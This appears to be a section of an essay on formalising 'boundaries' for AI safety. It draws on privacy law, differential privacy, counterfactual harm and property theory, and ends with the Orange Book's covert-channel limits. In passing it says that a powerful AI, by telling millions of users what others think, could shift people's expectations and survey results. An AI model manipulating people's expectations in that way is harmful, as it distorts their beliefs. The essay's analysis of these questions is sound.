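American courts have used a baseline of this kind for half a century. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so judges have to decide which kinds of surveillance count as a search. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), government agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth. They hadn't entered the booth, but the Supreme Court ruled that they had searched it. Justice John Marshall Harlan II proposed a two-part test. The person must have an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

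The legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam (1974) pointed out in *Perspectives on the Fourth Amendment* that if protection depends on what people expect, a government can remove it by announcing that it will watch everyone.

The Supreme Court took up the problem five years later in a case about a robbery in Baltimore. The victim had received threatening calls from a man who claimed to be the robber. At the request of the police, who had no warrant, the telephone company installed a pen register, a device that records which numbers a customer dials but not what anyone says. It showed a call from the suspect's home to the victim. In *Smith v. Maryland*, Justice Harry Blackmun (1979) held that using the pen register was not a search. He doubted that callers expect the numbers they dial to stay secret, since they know the company needs the numbers to connect calls and can record them. Even if the suspect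 did expect secrecy, Blackmun thought that expectation unreasonable because the suspect had voluntarily given the numbers to a third party.

In a footnote, Blackmun conceded that the test could fail. If the government announced on national television that its officers would enter any home without a warrant, people might no longer actually expect privacy there. Or a refugee from a totalitarian country might wrongly assume that the American police were listening to all their calls. Blackmun wrote that in such cases, where outside influences had "conditioned" someone's expectations, "a normative inquiry would be proper". The refugee is also a counterexample to fixing expectations at an earlier date, because life under the totalitarian government had already distorted the refugee's earlier expectations.

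Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting from Blackmun's majority opinion, objected that the majority hadn't explained when a normative inquiry was needed or why this case didn't call for one. Citing Amsterdam, he argued that the majority's reasoning would let officials open random samples of first-class mail as long as they announced it first. He also thought it pointless to speak of people "assuming" a risk when they have no realistic alternative to using a telephone. He wanted courts to ask which risks people should have to accept in a free and open society, which amounts to making the normative inquiry the whole test. That seems right for boundaries, because an acting system powerful enough to worry about is also likely to have a lot of influence over what people expect.

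In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, Matthew Kugler and Strahilevitz tested how easily expectations change, using surveys around *Riley v. California*. That unanimous and widely reported 2014 decision gave people more protection against police searches of their phones. Representative samples of Americans were surveyed just before the decision, just after it, and one and two years later. Right after the ruling, expectations of phone privacy rose slightly, but only among the 40% who said they had heard of it. A year later the effect had disappeared. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that, in the longer term, the circularity appears to be a myth.

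Their result is good evidence that court rulings don't easily change public opinion, but it is weaker evidence about boundaries, because *Riley* extended protection and most of the people surveyed would never have had the police search their phone. The patient in the institution learned what to expect from years of injections, a much stronger lesson than a news story. Kugler and Strahilevitz note that the federal government has never tried anything as brazen as the television announcement. The closest case they mention is the start of compulsory baggage screening for air passengers in 1973, but nobody surveyed passengers before and after it the way they did for *Riley*.

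In a later study, *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) ran a survey and an experiment. People told that a majority believes in a particular privacy right were significantly more likely to believe in it themselves than people told that a minority does. Precedent and government action had little effect, with one exception. Jacobi and Jaeger also warn that judges are likely to mistake their own expectations for society's, and would prefer judges to rely on scientific research. Surveys would at least establish what people expect, but they wouldn't show whether someone had taught people to expect too little, and an AI that tells millions of users what everyone else thinks could shift the results.

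Courts still use the test. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres. A lower court found that the suspect had no reasonable expectation of privacy in two hours of data he had voluntarily exposed to Google. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. According to Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location records, even for a limited time and even when a technology company holds them.

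Google's service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, and a user who knew this could hardly have predicted that no record existed. So "expectation" in this ruling seems to refer more to what users are entitled to than to what they predict. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but, according to Reason, wanted to reach it by treating the location data as the suspect's property instead of using the expectation test. Ownership doesn't change when people get used to losing what they own, though someone still has to decide what counts as property.

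### From beliefs to databases

Privacy researchers in statistics and computer science also began with beliefs, but with those of an observer. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that publishing statistics discloses a fact about a person if it lets someone determine that fact more accurately than they could have without the statistics. Ideally, then, an observer should learn nothing about any individual from a database that they couldn't have learned without it.

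The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet this goal. In her best-known example, an observer has heard that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little on its own. But if someone then publishes the average heights of women by nationality, the observer can work out Gross's height, even though her record was never in the database.

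The general proof uses the same trick. A useful database must give some answer that the observer couldn't have predicted. Suppose somebody has given the observer a secret about Gross, encrypted with that answer as the password. The observer can then read the secret only by using the database. Adding a little noise to the answers doesn't prevent this, because the encryption can tolerate small errors as long as the answers remain useful. Whether a publication reveals something about a person thus depends on what the observer already knows, which the publisher can neither control nor list in advance.

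Dwork therefore changed the baseline. Differential privacy compares what a calculation produces from the whole database with what it would produce from the same database without one person's data. Let M be a randomised calculation, such as a count with some random noise added. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and every set S of possible results,

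Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ]

D and D′ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. A smaller ε means the person's data makes less difference. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose Ann worries that a hospital's published statistics will lead her insurer to raise her premium. If the chance of this is 5% when the hospital leaves her record out, it is at most about 5.5% when the hospital includes it. This holds whatever the insurer already knows or believes, provided Ann's record affects the insurer's decision only through the published statistics.

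The guarantee is narrower than the one Dalenius wanted, but a hospital can meet it, which was not true of his. If Ann's insurer knows that she smokes and learns from the statistics that smokers get ill more often, it may raise her premium. Differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach, since the insurer would have learned the same thing without her record.

The same definition could instead require that the acting system change the probability of any inner state by a factor of at most e^ε. The patient's expectations then wouldn't matter, so getting used to the injections wouldn't make them acceptable. A nightly sedative that reduces the chance of light sleep from one half to zero would fail for every finite ε. The machine that chooses between a sedative and a stimulant by tossing a fair coin would still pass with ε = 0, just as it left the inner-state shift at zero.

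The inward version also brings back the problem that "without the AI" has no precise meaning, as the case of the carer's AI showed. Databases mostly don't have this problem, because a hospital can define "without Ann's data" precisely by deleting her record and running the same calculation again.

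## Can consent, duties or norms supply the baseline?

None of the baselines so far depends directly on whether a patient asked for the nightly sedative. Most people would say that the request determines whether giving the sedative violates a boundary, so perhaps the baseline should be what the protected system has agreed to, or what others owe it.

### Crossings that a decision rule allows

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch describes a harmless crossing between Alex and Bailey, two paramecia (single-celled organisms that can exchange DNA). Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary for the exchange. If Alex does this without disrupting Bailey's decision rule, and Bailey's rule also opens Bailey's boundary, DNA crosses without a violation. Infiltration may still rise, because the DNA gets inside without passing through Bailey's senses. The baseline is whatever Bailey's own rule admits,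 and only crossings beyond that count against Alex.

This works well for paramecia, but a decision rule only describes how a system behaves, and some behavior lets attackers in. An influenza virus attaches to molecules on a cell's surface, and the cell then takes it in much as it takes in useful material. The virus breaks Critch's requirement that the rule keep working only later, when it turns the cell over to making more viruses. A mugger who demands a wallet at knifepoint doesn't break that requirement, because the victim uses their decision rule to weigh the options and hand over the wallet, and the rule will work just as well the next day.

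Consent normally has to be informed and free, but Critch's definition of a decision rule includes neither condition. He does point to the Belmont Report (1979), which includes both. The report sets out American ethical principles for research on people, and Critch considers it one of the most direct statements of how science, a powerful non-human institution, should treat human beings. It requires researchers to give people enough information, make sure they understand it, and obtain their agreement without coercion or undue influence, though someone has to judge what counts as undue.

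### Permission for one purpose

Agreement also has limits. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, gives the example of hiring an electrician. Normally the outside world should affect your home only through your decisions. Hiring an electrician opens that boundary for the repairs, which then act as a new boundary between the electrician and the rest of your life. The electrician may not sneak in to unplug your heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault.

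Critch gives no formula for this, but an obvious candidate adds the agreed activity, R, to what the observer already knows:

Out-of-scope infiltration = I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ, Rₜ )

If a patient has agreed to a sedative and R records each dose, the doses no longer add to the score. Unfortunately, injections the patient didn't agree to can also stop counting. This happens with the machine that tosses a fair coin to choose between a sedative and a stimulant, if the patient agrees only to the sedative. An observer who knows which nights brought the sedative also knows that every other night brought the stimulant. The environment adds nothing to the prediction, so the score drops from 1 bit to zero, although the patient agreed to only half of the injections.

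Purpose is even harder to put into a formula. In another of Critch's examples, the electrician hacks your broken thermostat to email your mother from your account. The electrician has touched only electrical equipment, but the emails do nothing to fix the thermostat. Critch thinks that even an email asking her to bring wire cutters would cross a boundary, because thermostats aren't supposed to send email and electricians aren't supposed to use your account. But if the electrician overhears you discussing a television series on the phone and makes a joke about it, you can laugh and forget it. Both acts fall outside the job, and telling them apart requires knowing a good deal about how people treat tradesmen, phone calls and email accounts.

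Critch wants AI to work under a scope as well as a goal, and calls this scoped consequentialism. The scope limits the methods as well as the result, and sometimes what the worker should think about. He thinks it is a mistake to combine the scope and the goal into one objective function. An impact penalty does combine them, so a large enough reward can always outweigh it.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

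Work on harm has reached the same difficulty by a different route. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual comparative account of harm into a quantity that an AI could calculate and try to keep low. The harm done by action a in circumstances x, given that it led to outcome y, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max( 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) )

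Here ā is the default action, Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced in the same case, and U is the affected person's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for them. The formula counts only the possibilities in which the default would have been better, so one patient's recovery can't cancel another's death.

In their main example, a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. Survival is 80% with either treatment.

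| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The last column shows the expected harm when the default is no treatment and survival counts as 1. The allergy strikes patients regardless of whether they would have recovered on their own, so half of the 20% who die from Treatment 2 would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

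Survival rates alone can't explain that preference. If the inner state records only whether the patient lives, the inner-state shift can't explain it either, because the shift is about 0.28 bits for both treatments. Telling the treatments apart requires a causal model of what would have happened to each patient, and nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The paper proves that this need is general. Under fairly weak conditions, any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will make an AI that maximises it needlessly harmful after some change in the environment, even if the AI is retrained.

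Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. They tested this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. Lowering the dose from the one with the best average effect could reduce expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. This result depends on the assumed causal model and on using no drug as the default.

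### What a doctor owes and a mule farmer doesn't

Richens and colleagues let whoever asks the question choose the default, and say they offer no general method for choosing it. They illustrate this with variations on the two treatments. The table adds the harm their model implies once the patient has died.

| What happened | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1 gives nothing | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
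| A bystander with no duty of care gives nothing | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor follows guidelines and gives Treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.5 |
| The same doctor | Treatment 2 | 0 |

The doctor in the first row and the bystander do the same thing, and the patient dies of the same disease. The harm differs only because the doctor had a duty to act. In an example from a reply posted under Critch's Part 3b, a doctor who doesn't help a heart attack victim has done harm but a mule farmer who doesn't help has not, because we expect only the doctor to help.

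A default based on duty also gives a sensible answer about the carer's AI that stops giving scheduled medicine, a case the inaction baselines handled badly. If the AI has taken over the nurse's job, the default action is to give the dose, and stopping counts as harm. We don't need to work out what the nurse would have done if nobody had installed the AI. But the formula takes the duty as an input, so someone has to establish it from a contract, a professional code or a moral argument.

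### A default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, apply the default to the outcome instead of the action. In their definition, an event harms someone if the person's utility ends up below a default level, d, and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their definition of causation also handles preemption. They reserve the term "strict harm" for cases in which the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

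They apply this to a self-driving car that meets a stationary car on a motorway. The self-driving car has 8 seconds before a collision, and its designers allow 10 seconds for a driver to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. If those were the only two options, the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle unhurt. If the model includes that third option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which alternatives were available, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

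The default level depends on the context, particularly on what people are entitled to expect. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who depends on tips and almost always gets them, but not a waiter in a European country where tips are unusual. Likewise, a golfer who decides against giving a friend a set of clubs has only failed to benefit him, but withholding them is a harm if the friend is his long-serving caddy and has received new clubs every season. Beckers and colleagues deliberately give no general recipe for setting the default, d. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it turns disagreement about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain into disagreement about d.

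Each side objects to the other's kind of default, one being a default action and the other a default level of well-being. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who then has a rare and terrible reaction. If the recommended treatment is the default action, the doctor did no harm, a conclusion Beckers and colleagues think is plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply moral approval, so one can compare with no treatment instead, as in the third row of the table. They then describe a case in which Alice steals money from Bob and a kind colleague replaces it. Bob ends up with what he expected to have, so under the obvious default level the theft harmed nobody.

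Both objections succeed, in that either kind of default gives a bad answer if someone sets it carelessly. The two definitions also share a weakness when applied to boundaries. If a machine secretly sedates a patient who then sleeps better and never suffers for it, neither definition necessarily counts this as harm. A patient who values deciding what enters their body could still object. The utility function could account for that objection, but only if it represents how much the patient values being asked.

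### Sovereignty plus agreements

The reply under Part 3b that mentions the mule farmer also proposes a source for the missing defaults. It starts from the premise that we can't rely on forcing people to do things they haven't agreed to. People can't control each other's actions or observe each other's experience. The commenter calls this individual sovereignty and thinks Markov blankets could formalise it. On top of this default, people add a finite number of agreements with limited scope. The doctor has agreed to treat the patient for payment, but the farmer has made no such agreement.

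This proposal bases its default on people's current inability to control one another's actions or read one another's thoughts. If an AI becomes able to do either to someone, the default disappears just when that person needs it. The proposal is attractive because most of it seems observable. Conditional mutual information would show who affected whom, and a record of agreements would list the exceptions. But sovereignty has to be a right that holds even against those with the power to override it, and mutual information can't establish a right.

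Some places require people to help strangers in danger. Vermont can fine someone up to $100 for failing to give reasonable help when they could do so safely, while most American states impose no general duty. The commenter says that people agree to such laws by living in the society that has them. David Hume attacked this idea in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared it to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he would drown if he left. If staying counts as agreement, a company could say that residents consent to whatever its machines do in their city. A defender could drop the duty to rescue and say that neglect, however bad, is not a boundary violation. That is consistent, but respect for boundaries would then cover only part of what people want from a carer's AI.

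**People who cannot consent.** An unconscious accident victim needs surgery but can't agree to open their boundary. If sovereignty can be set aside only by agreement, the operation is forbidden. Doctors operate anyway, presuming that the patient would agree, which replaces actual consent with a counterfactual. Babies may have no earlier wishes on which to base that presumption. The Belmont Report tells researchers to let people with limited understanding choose as far as they are able, and to seek permission from someone likely to understand their situation and act in their best interest. This is reasonable, but deciding what is in someone's best interest requires a judgement about welfare, which the boundary approach was meant to avoid.

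**Disputes over what was agreed.** In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, who had asked for euthanasia in writing when she could still decide. The doctor first put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. She still stirred during the procedure, and relatives held her. Her written request left it unclear whether she would have to ask again when the time came. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court held in 2020 that doctors may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia. The courts had to decide what her words meant and whether they outweighed her later resistance, which a complete record of every flow across her boundary wouldn't have settled.

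Ambiguous requests to AI systems, like those in the benchmark of office tasks, cause smaller versions of the same dispute.

### Contextual integrity

Nobody can negotiate every flow of information in advance, and people mostly rely on shared norms instead. The most developed test of this kind comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who introduced contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and expanded it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that a right to privacy is a right neither to secrecy nor to control over information, but to its appropriate flow. What is appropriate depends on the social context, such as health care, education or friendship. Five parameters describe a flow:

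- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes

A patient tells a doctor about a heart condition, and the doctor tells a cardiologist in confidence. This fits the norms of health care. If the doctor sells the same fact to the patient's employer, the recipient and the transmission principle have changed, and the flow violates those norms even though it may carry the same number of bits. Consent is only one possible transmission principle. For example, the law may require a doctor to report an infectious disease to a health authority, and the report can be appropriate even if the patient objects.

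To judge a new practice, one describes it using the five parameters and compares it with the established norms of its context. If it departs from them, Nissenbaum presumes that it violates privacy, because established norms often reflect a balance of interests that people have worked out over a long time. A defender of the new practice can overturn this presumption by showing that it serves the purposes of the context, and moral and political values such as fairness and freedom, better than the established norms do. In health care, scaring patients away from doctors would count against a practice even if the practice made billing cheaper.

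One of her examples is public records that, for a long time, anyone could read, but only by going to the office that held them. Putting these records online leaves them just as public in law, but lets people anywhere search and combine them. A test based only on whether the information was already public would miss this change. Under contextual integrity the change counts, and the next step is to judge whether the gain in openness is worth it.

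Once someone supplies the norms, a computer can check whether a sequence of messages obeys some of them, though not whether the norms are good. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), by Adam Barth, Nissenbaum and colleagues, writes norms as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened and what must happen later. The paper expresses parts of American privacy laws covering health, banking and children's data in this way.

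Contextual integrity fits exfiltration better than infiltration, because it concerns information about a person passing to others. It can be partly extended to infiltration. An injection has a sender, a recipient and terms, such as "on prescription and with the patient's consent", but it may convey no information about anyone. A full extension would also need norms for influence, which Nissenbaum's framework doesn't supply.

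The presumption can also protect bad practices. In the institution where staff sedate everybody, sedation is the established norm. An investigator could still condemn it at Nissenbaum's second stage, or could avoid the presumption by treating medicine as a whole, not this institution, as the context. The result then depends on who chooses the context. With AI, there may be no established norm to presume in favour of. People use the same chatbot for medical questions, shopping and companionship, and a doctor, a shop assistant and a friend are subject to different norms about what they may remember or pass on.

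### Counting bits or making judgements

If Critch adopted any of these baselines, he would lose an important advantage of boundaries, which is that observers can often check them by counting bits. Observers usually have to infer preferences from behaviour, so in Part 3b he advises readers to "Define boundaries in terms of information flow, not preferences". He also avoids saying that humans *prefer* others to respect a boundary, because he wants boundaries to be more fundamental than preferences. A commenter objected that preferences are part of the world too, and that the preferences of a program with open source code might be completely visible, but agreed that boundaries are usually easier to see from outside. Consent given under a misunderstanding, or a duty that two professions interpret differently, is much harder to see than a boundary or a preference.

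There is a good case for accepting that loss, because the number of bits alone could never settle whether a flow was a violation. Someone had to choose φ, decide what doing nothing meant, or pick the date for a starting state, and each choice could turn a violation into an innocent flow. These choices already favoured somebody, and calling them technical made this harder to notice. A speed camera measures speed objectively although a council sets the limit, and drivers can dispute the limit without doubting the camera. Infiltration scores could work the same way, with the measurement kept separate from an openly stated norm. Beckers and colleagues make a similar argument about causal models, which allow more than one verdict but require people to say exactly what they disagree about.

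The argument against using consent, duties or norms as the baseline is that boundaries were supposed to spare us this work. If an AI must know whether a person understood a request, whether they agreed freely and what a good nurse owes a patient, it must already understand much of human ethics, and the boundary has made the original problem only a little smaller. Norms also vary between places, as tipping does, which weakens Critch's hope that parties with very different values could agree on what a boundary is. Many of the living systems he wanted to cover, such as cells, have no norms.

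How much this matters depends on what people ask the AI to do. An AI that only answers questions could, by default, never cross a boundary without a request. Most moral views would support that default, and it would need few exceptions. An AI that runs a hospital ward would need exceptions covering most of medical ethics, because it would have to treat unconscious patients, report infections, interpret old directives and notice when a frightened patient agrees only to please the staff.

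## Is a violation a line or a matter of degree?

Comparing a flow with any baseline produces a number, but someone must still decide which numbers count as violations. One option is to count any flow above the baseline as a violation. Another is to treat violation as a matter of degree, so that one flow can be worse than another without either being forbidden.

### Any flow at all

Critch's perfect information boundary, with no infiltration and no exfiltration, is an obvious place to draw the line. People with very different values could agree on it, because nobody has to argue for zero over some other number. But no physical boundary meets this standard. When two people share a room, each inhales some of what the other exhales, and the gas enters the blood without passing through the senses.

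In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue between Lakin and the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), the forum user miyazono asked which toxins one may feed someone, and in what quantity, before it becomes a boundary violation. The examples were the carbon dioxide in one's breath, a little ethanol, and a lot of ethanol. miyazono found it hard to think of a single convincing rule, but allowed that one might exist.

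A line at zero forbids all three. Outdoor air is about 0.04% carbon dioxide and exhaled air about 4%, so people who share an office would violate each other's boundaries all day. In the dialogue, davidad agreed that boundaries can't cover everything and that an AI would probably need a separate specification for clean air. But that specification needs a limit too, like the American workplace rule that caps carbon dioxide at 0.5% of the air, averaged over eight hours. A strict line also blocks intrusions that people want. As davidad pointed out, an overzealous guardian of boundaries would stop a surgeon from operating on a patient who had consented.

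A graded score should at least rank miyazono's three cases, but a score in bits doesn't. Suppose two machines each toss a coin to decide whether to add ethanol to a patient's drip, one a drop and the other a lethal dose. A full description of the patient's blood would reveal how either coin landed, so each machine scores 1 bit.

Even if a score ranked the cases correctly, someone would still have to set the limit beyond which a flow is forbidden. Similarly, the definition of differential privacy works for any value of ε, its limit on privacy loss, so whoever publishes the data has to choose one.

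### Pennies, photons and pollution

Political philosophers have debated small boundary crossings for fifty years, because property rights also seem to draw a line. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick observed that in the natural rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates someone's rights. He asked how this principle could extend to risk. One could multiply the probability of a harm by its size and call anything at or above a fixed value a violation. But if losing a penny for certain counts, the fixed value can't be higher than a penny. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £10,000 reaches that value, so almost every car journey would violate somebody's rights.

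Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that rights of this kind, which go back to John Locke, are so strict about pollution that they would seriously restrict ordinary freedom, yet may be too lax about risks that never lead to damage. Infiltration partly avoids the second problem because it averages over what could happen instead of depending on actual damage. But it gives rare intrusions very little weight, as the copied bit showed.

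Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant that comes from many sources, such as cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories. Its only effect is to make people itch once a year, in proportion to how much lands on their skin. If people own their bodies, and the strength of their rights doesn't depend on the size of the harm, then making one person itch requires as much social good to justify as taking a spare kidney. Because so many people would itch, most industry and transport would be impermissible.

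Nozick held that others may cross your boundary if they compensate you adequately. Sobel stresses that this rule permits planned crossings, rather than only requiring compensation for past ones. It seems a poor rule for protecting people from a powerful AI, which might be able to afford to compensate them for many crossings.

As Econlib (2014) recounts, the philosopher Michael Huemer borrows an example from the economist David Friedman. Firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's house clearly violates the neighbour's property rights. Turning on a lamp also sends photons next door, but nobody thinks this is a violation. The two acts differ mostly in the amount of light. Huemer concludes that the broad outlines of property are natural, but law or convention must settle many details.

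miyazono suggested something similar for boundaries. Some have an obvious location, but others, such as property or the sovereignty of a town, depend on culture and local law. Builders could then design an AI to respect the boundaries that the law already protects, without having to derive every limit from first principles.

Defenders of strong property rights have tried to keep a firm line without counting light from a lamp as a violation. *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard's Critics Actually Read* (2015) explains that critics of the economist Murray Rothbard had claimed strict property rights would let your neighbour stop you from using any electronic device. Rothbard had replied that a crossing counts as an invasion only if it also interferes with the owner's use or enjoyment of the property. His critic Gene Callahan asked what had happened to the principle that value is subjective.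 If only owners can judge what bothers them, nobody else can decide that radio waves don't bother an owner.

The Foundation for Economic Education defends Rothbard by pointing out that he had already separated trespass from nuisance. In common law, walking across someone's lawn is trespass even if it does no damage, whereas noise or smoke is normally a nuisance only if it interferes substantially and unreasonably with the use of land. The law therefore draws a line for some intrusions and judges others by degree.

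Airborne particles fall between the two. In *Bradley v. American Smelting* (1985), landowners sued over microscopic particles of arsenic and cadmium from a copper smelter. The Washington Supreme Court accepted that such particles could be a trespass, but required proof of actual and substantial damage. The court reasoned that otherwise everyone within a hundred miles of a factory could sue.

Another reply is that a right nobody could exercise can't be the right we meant. Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka describe someone who inadvertently sends a bit of stone a hundred yards, where it lightly flicks another person's hand, and they count this as a violation of self-ownership. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018), a philosophy blog, objects that if this is a violation, either everyone's right to exclude intrusions is constantly violated or nobody is free to do anything.

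This sets a lower bound on a boundary limit, because the limit must at least permit what ordinary neighbours do to each other. It helps less with new kinds of intrusion, such as an AI system's effects on the nervous system, because there are no ordinary neighbours to compare with.

Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* treats violation as a matter of degree. It concludes that the strength of the protection should depend on how serious the harm is, so a small benefit to society could justify causing an itch but not the loss of a kidney. The Mises Institute reports an objection from the philosopher Mulkeen: if enough social benefit can outweigh a minor boundary crossing, rights seem to matter less than social utility, which is what defenders of rights wanted to deny. This objection has more force against large crossings than small ones. Few people would mind if the benefits of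 transport outweighed their right not to itch, but many would mind if taking a kidney merely required a larger benefit.

### Scoring by the worst-off citizen

davidad has proposed a graded score that prevents some of these trades. In a tweet from August 2022, which *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* reproduces, he describes a "night watchman Singleton", a single dominant AI that does no more and no less than guarantee its citizens a baseline level of security. Its utility function is "the minimum over all citizens" of how far their boundaries are violated and how far they fall short of baseline access to natural resources. A violation counts as negative, and no violation as zero.

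The wording doesn't explain how to combine the two quantities. The simplest reading uses whichever is worse for each citizen:

U = minᵢ min( −vᵢ, −rᵢ )

Here vᵢ is how much citizen i's boundary is violated, and rᵢ is how far that citizen falls short of the baseline resources.

Taking the minimum stops many tiny crossings from adding up to one large one. If the guardian added up the violations instead, a million people with 0.00001 units each would count the same as one person with 10 units. Under davidad's rule, the one person's violation is a million times worse, so the guardian would never sacrifice one citizen to spare everyone else a trivial harm.

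However, the rule ignores everyone except the worst-off person. If one citizen is at −10 and the guardian can't help them, letting everyone else fall from 0 to −9 doesn't change the guardian's utility. The unreachability penalty has a similar flaw, since it is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A common fix is to compare outcomes by the second-worst-off citizen when the worst-off are equal, then by the third, and so on. The guardian would then protect the others, although it would still need a common scale for comparing an injection in one person with stolen secrets in another.

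In December 2022, davidad proposed looking for a set of features of the world's future such that existential safety is highly probable if all of them are "near 0". He also expected that holding them at 0 would be feasible. The safety claim requires only that the features be near 0, and davidad doesn't say how near.

### What a limit of 0.1 bits allows

Even for a single person, a limit means little until someone chooses the aggregation function, which combines the leakage from each step. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.1 bits per step and examines 1,000 steps. In one case, 0.08 bits leak in at every step, while in the other, a single intrusion of 1 bit is the only leak.

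| Aggregation function | Steady leak of 0.08 bits | One intrusion of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.08, passes | 1, fails |
| Average | 0.08, passes | 0.001, passes |
| Discounted average, intrusion at the first step | 0.08, passes | 0.01, passes |
| Discounted average, intrusion after 500 steps | 0.08, passes | 0.00007, passes |
| Sum | 80 | 1 |

The discounted average here gives each step 99% of the weight of the one before, so an intrusion counts about 1/150 as much if it happens 500 steps later. That discounting makes sense for money but seems hard to defend for someone's body.

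The steady leak stays within the limit whether we use the maximum or the average. In the earlier example of a process that copies a fair outside bit into the viscera, 0.08 bits corresponds to copying about a third of the time. Something outside the person would therefore set the inner bit on about 330 of the 1,000 steps without breaking the limit.

Limiting the sum to 10 bits would rule out the steady leak but permit the single intrusion, so a regulator who wants to stop both also needs to limit the maximum. The 80 bits measure separate information if the outside bit is new at every step, but if the same outside fact keeps leaking in and the viscera keep no record of it, the sum counts that fact repeatedly.

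*Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* distinguishes actions that violate a boundary, such as injecting someone with harmless saline, from actions that destroy it, such as injecting a deadly poison, and argues that preventing destruction is more important. A commenter on the post asks whether enough violations can amount to destruction. For example, a person could have to submit to several saline injections a day, or thieves could take things from a house so often that the owner can't accumulate any property. No single injection or theft is much worse than the last, so a measure based only on the most severe single violation would miss the change.

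The length of a time step also affects the result. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch says that future work could add a parameter for the resolution of the time steps, but that he doesn't think it crucial. It isn't crucial for his definition of a perfect boundary, because zero leakage is zero at any step length, but it is for a limit on leakage. If 0.8 bits leak in evenly over a minute, the score is 0.8 when a step lasts a minute and 0.08 when it lasts six seconds. Stating the limit in bits per second makes the average independent of step length, but the maximum would still depend on it.

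The combined leak from several sources can also be much larger than the sum of their separate leaks. Suppose ten devices all relay the same outside bit, each with a 3.3% chance of copying it into the viscera, and never two at once. With the other nine switched off, each device leaks about 0.0008 bits per step. Together they copy the bit 33% of the time and leak 0.08 bits, about ten times the sum of their separate leaks. Testing the devices one at a time would therefore greatly underestimate the total.

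### The Orange Book's limits

Computer security engineers have used limits on information flow in practice. The Orange Book (US Department of Defense, 1985) sets out criteria for judging how far one can trust a computer system. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* deals with routes that let a program pass on information against the system's security policy. For example, a program with access to secrets could vary how quickly the machine responds, and another program could read the delays as a code.

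The guideline gives three figures:

| Rate of the covert channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | "High", so one shouldn't call the system secure |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Over 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit its use, wherever possible |

None of these figures is based on an estimate of harm. The highest is roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, on the grounds that a system shouldn't be called secure if secrets can escape as fast as an ordinary device prints text. By the same reasoning, the figure would be far higher today, although secrets haven't become less valuable. The limit of 1 bit per second reflects the difficulty of closing slow channels. Closing one often means slowing the machine for all its legitimate users, and some channels are built deep into a system's design.

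A rate of 1 bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, or several pages of text. The standard American encryption key of the time was 56 bits long. A spy would need less than a minute to steal one at 1 bit per second, and about nine minutes at the audit rate of 1 bit in 10 seconds.

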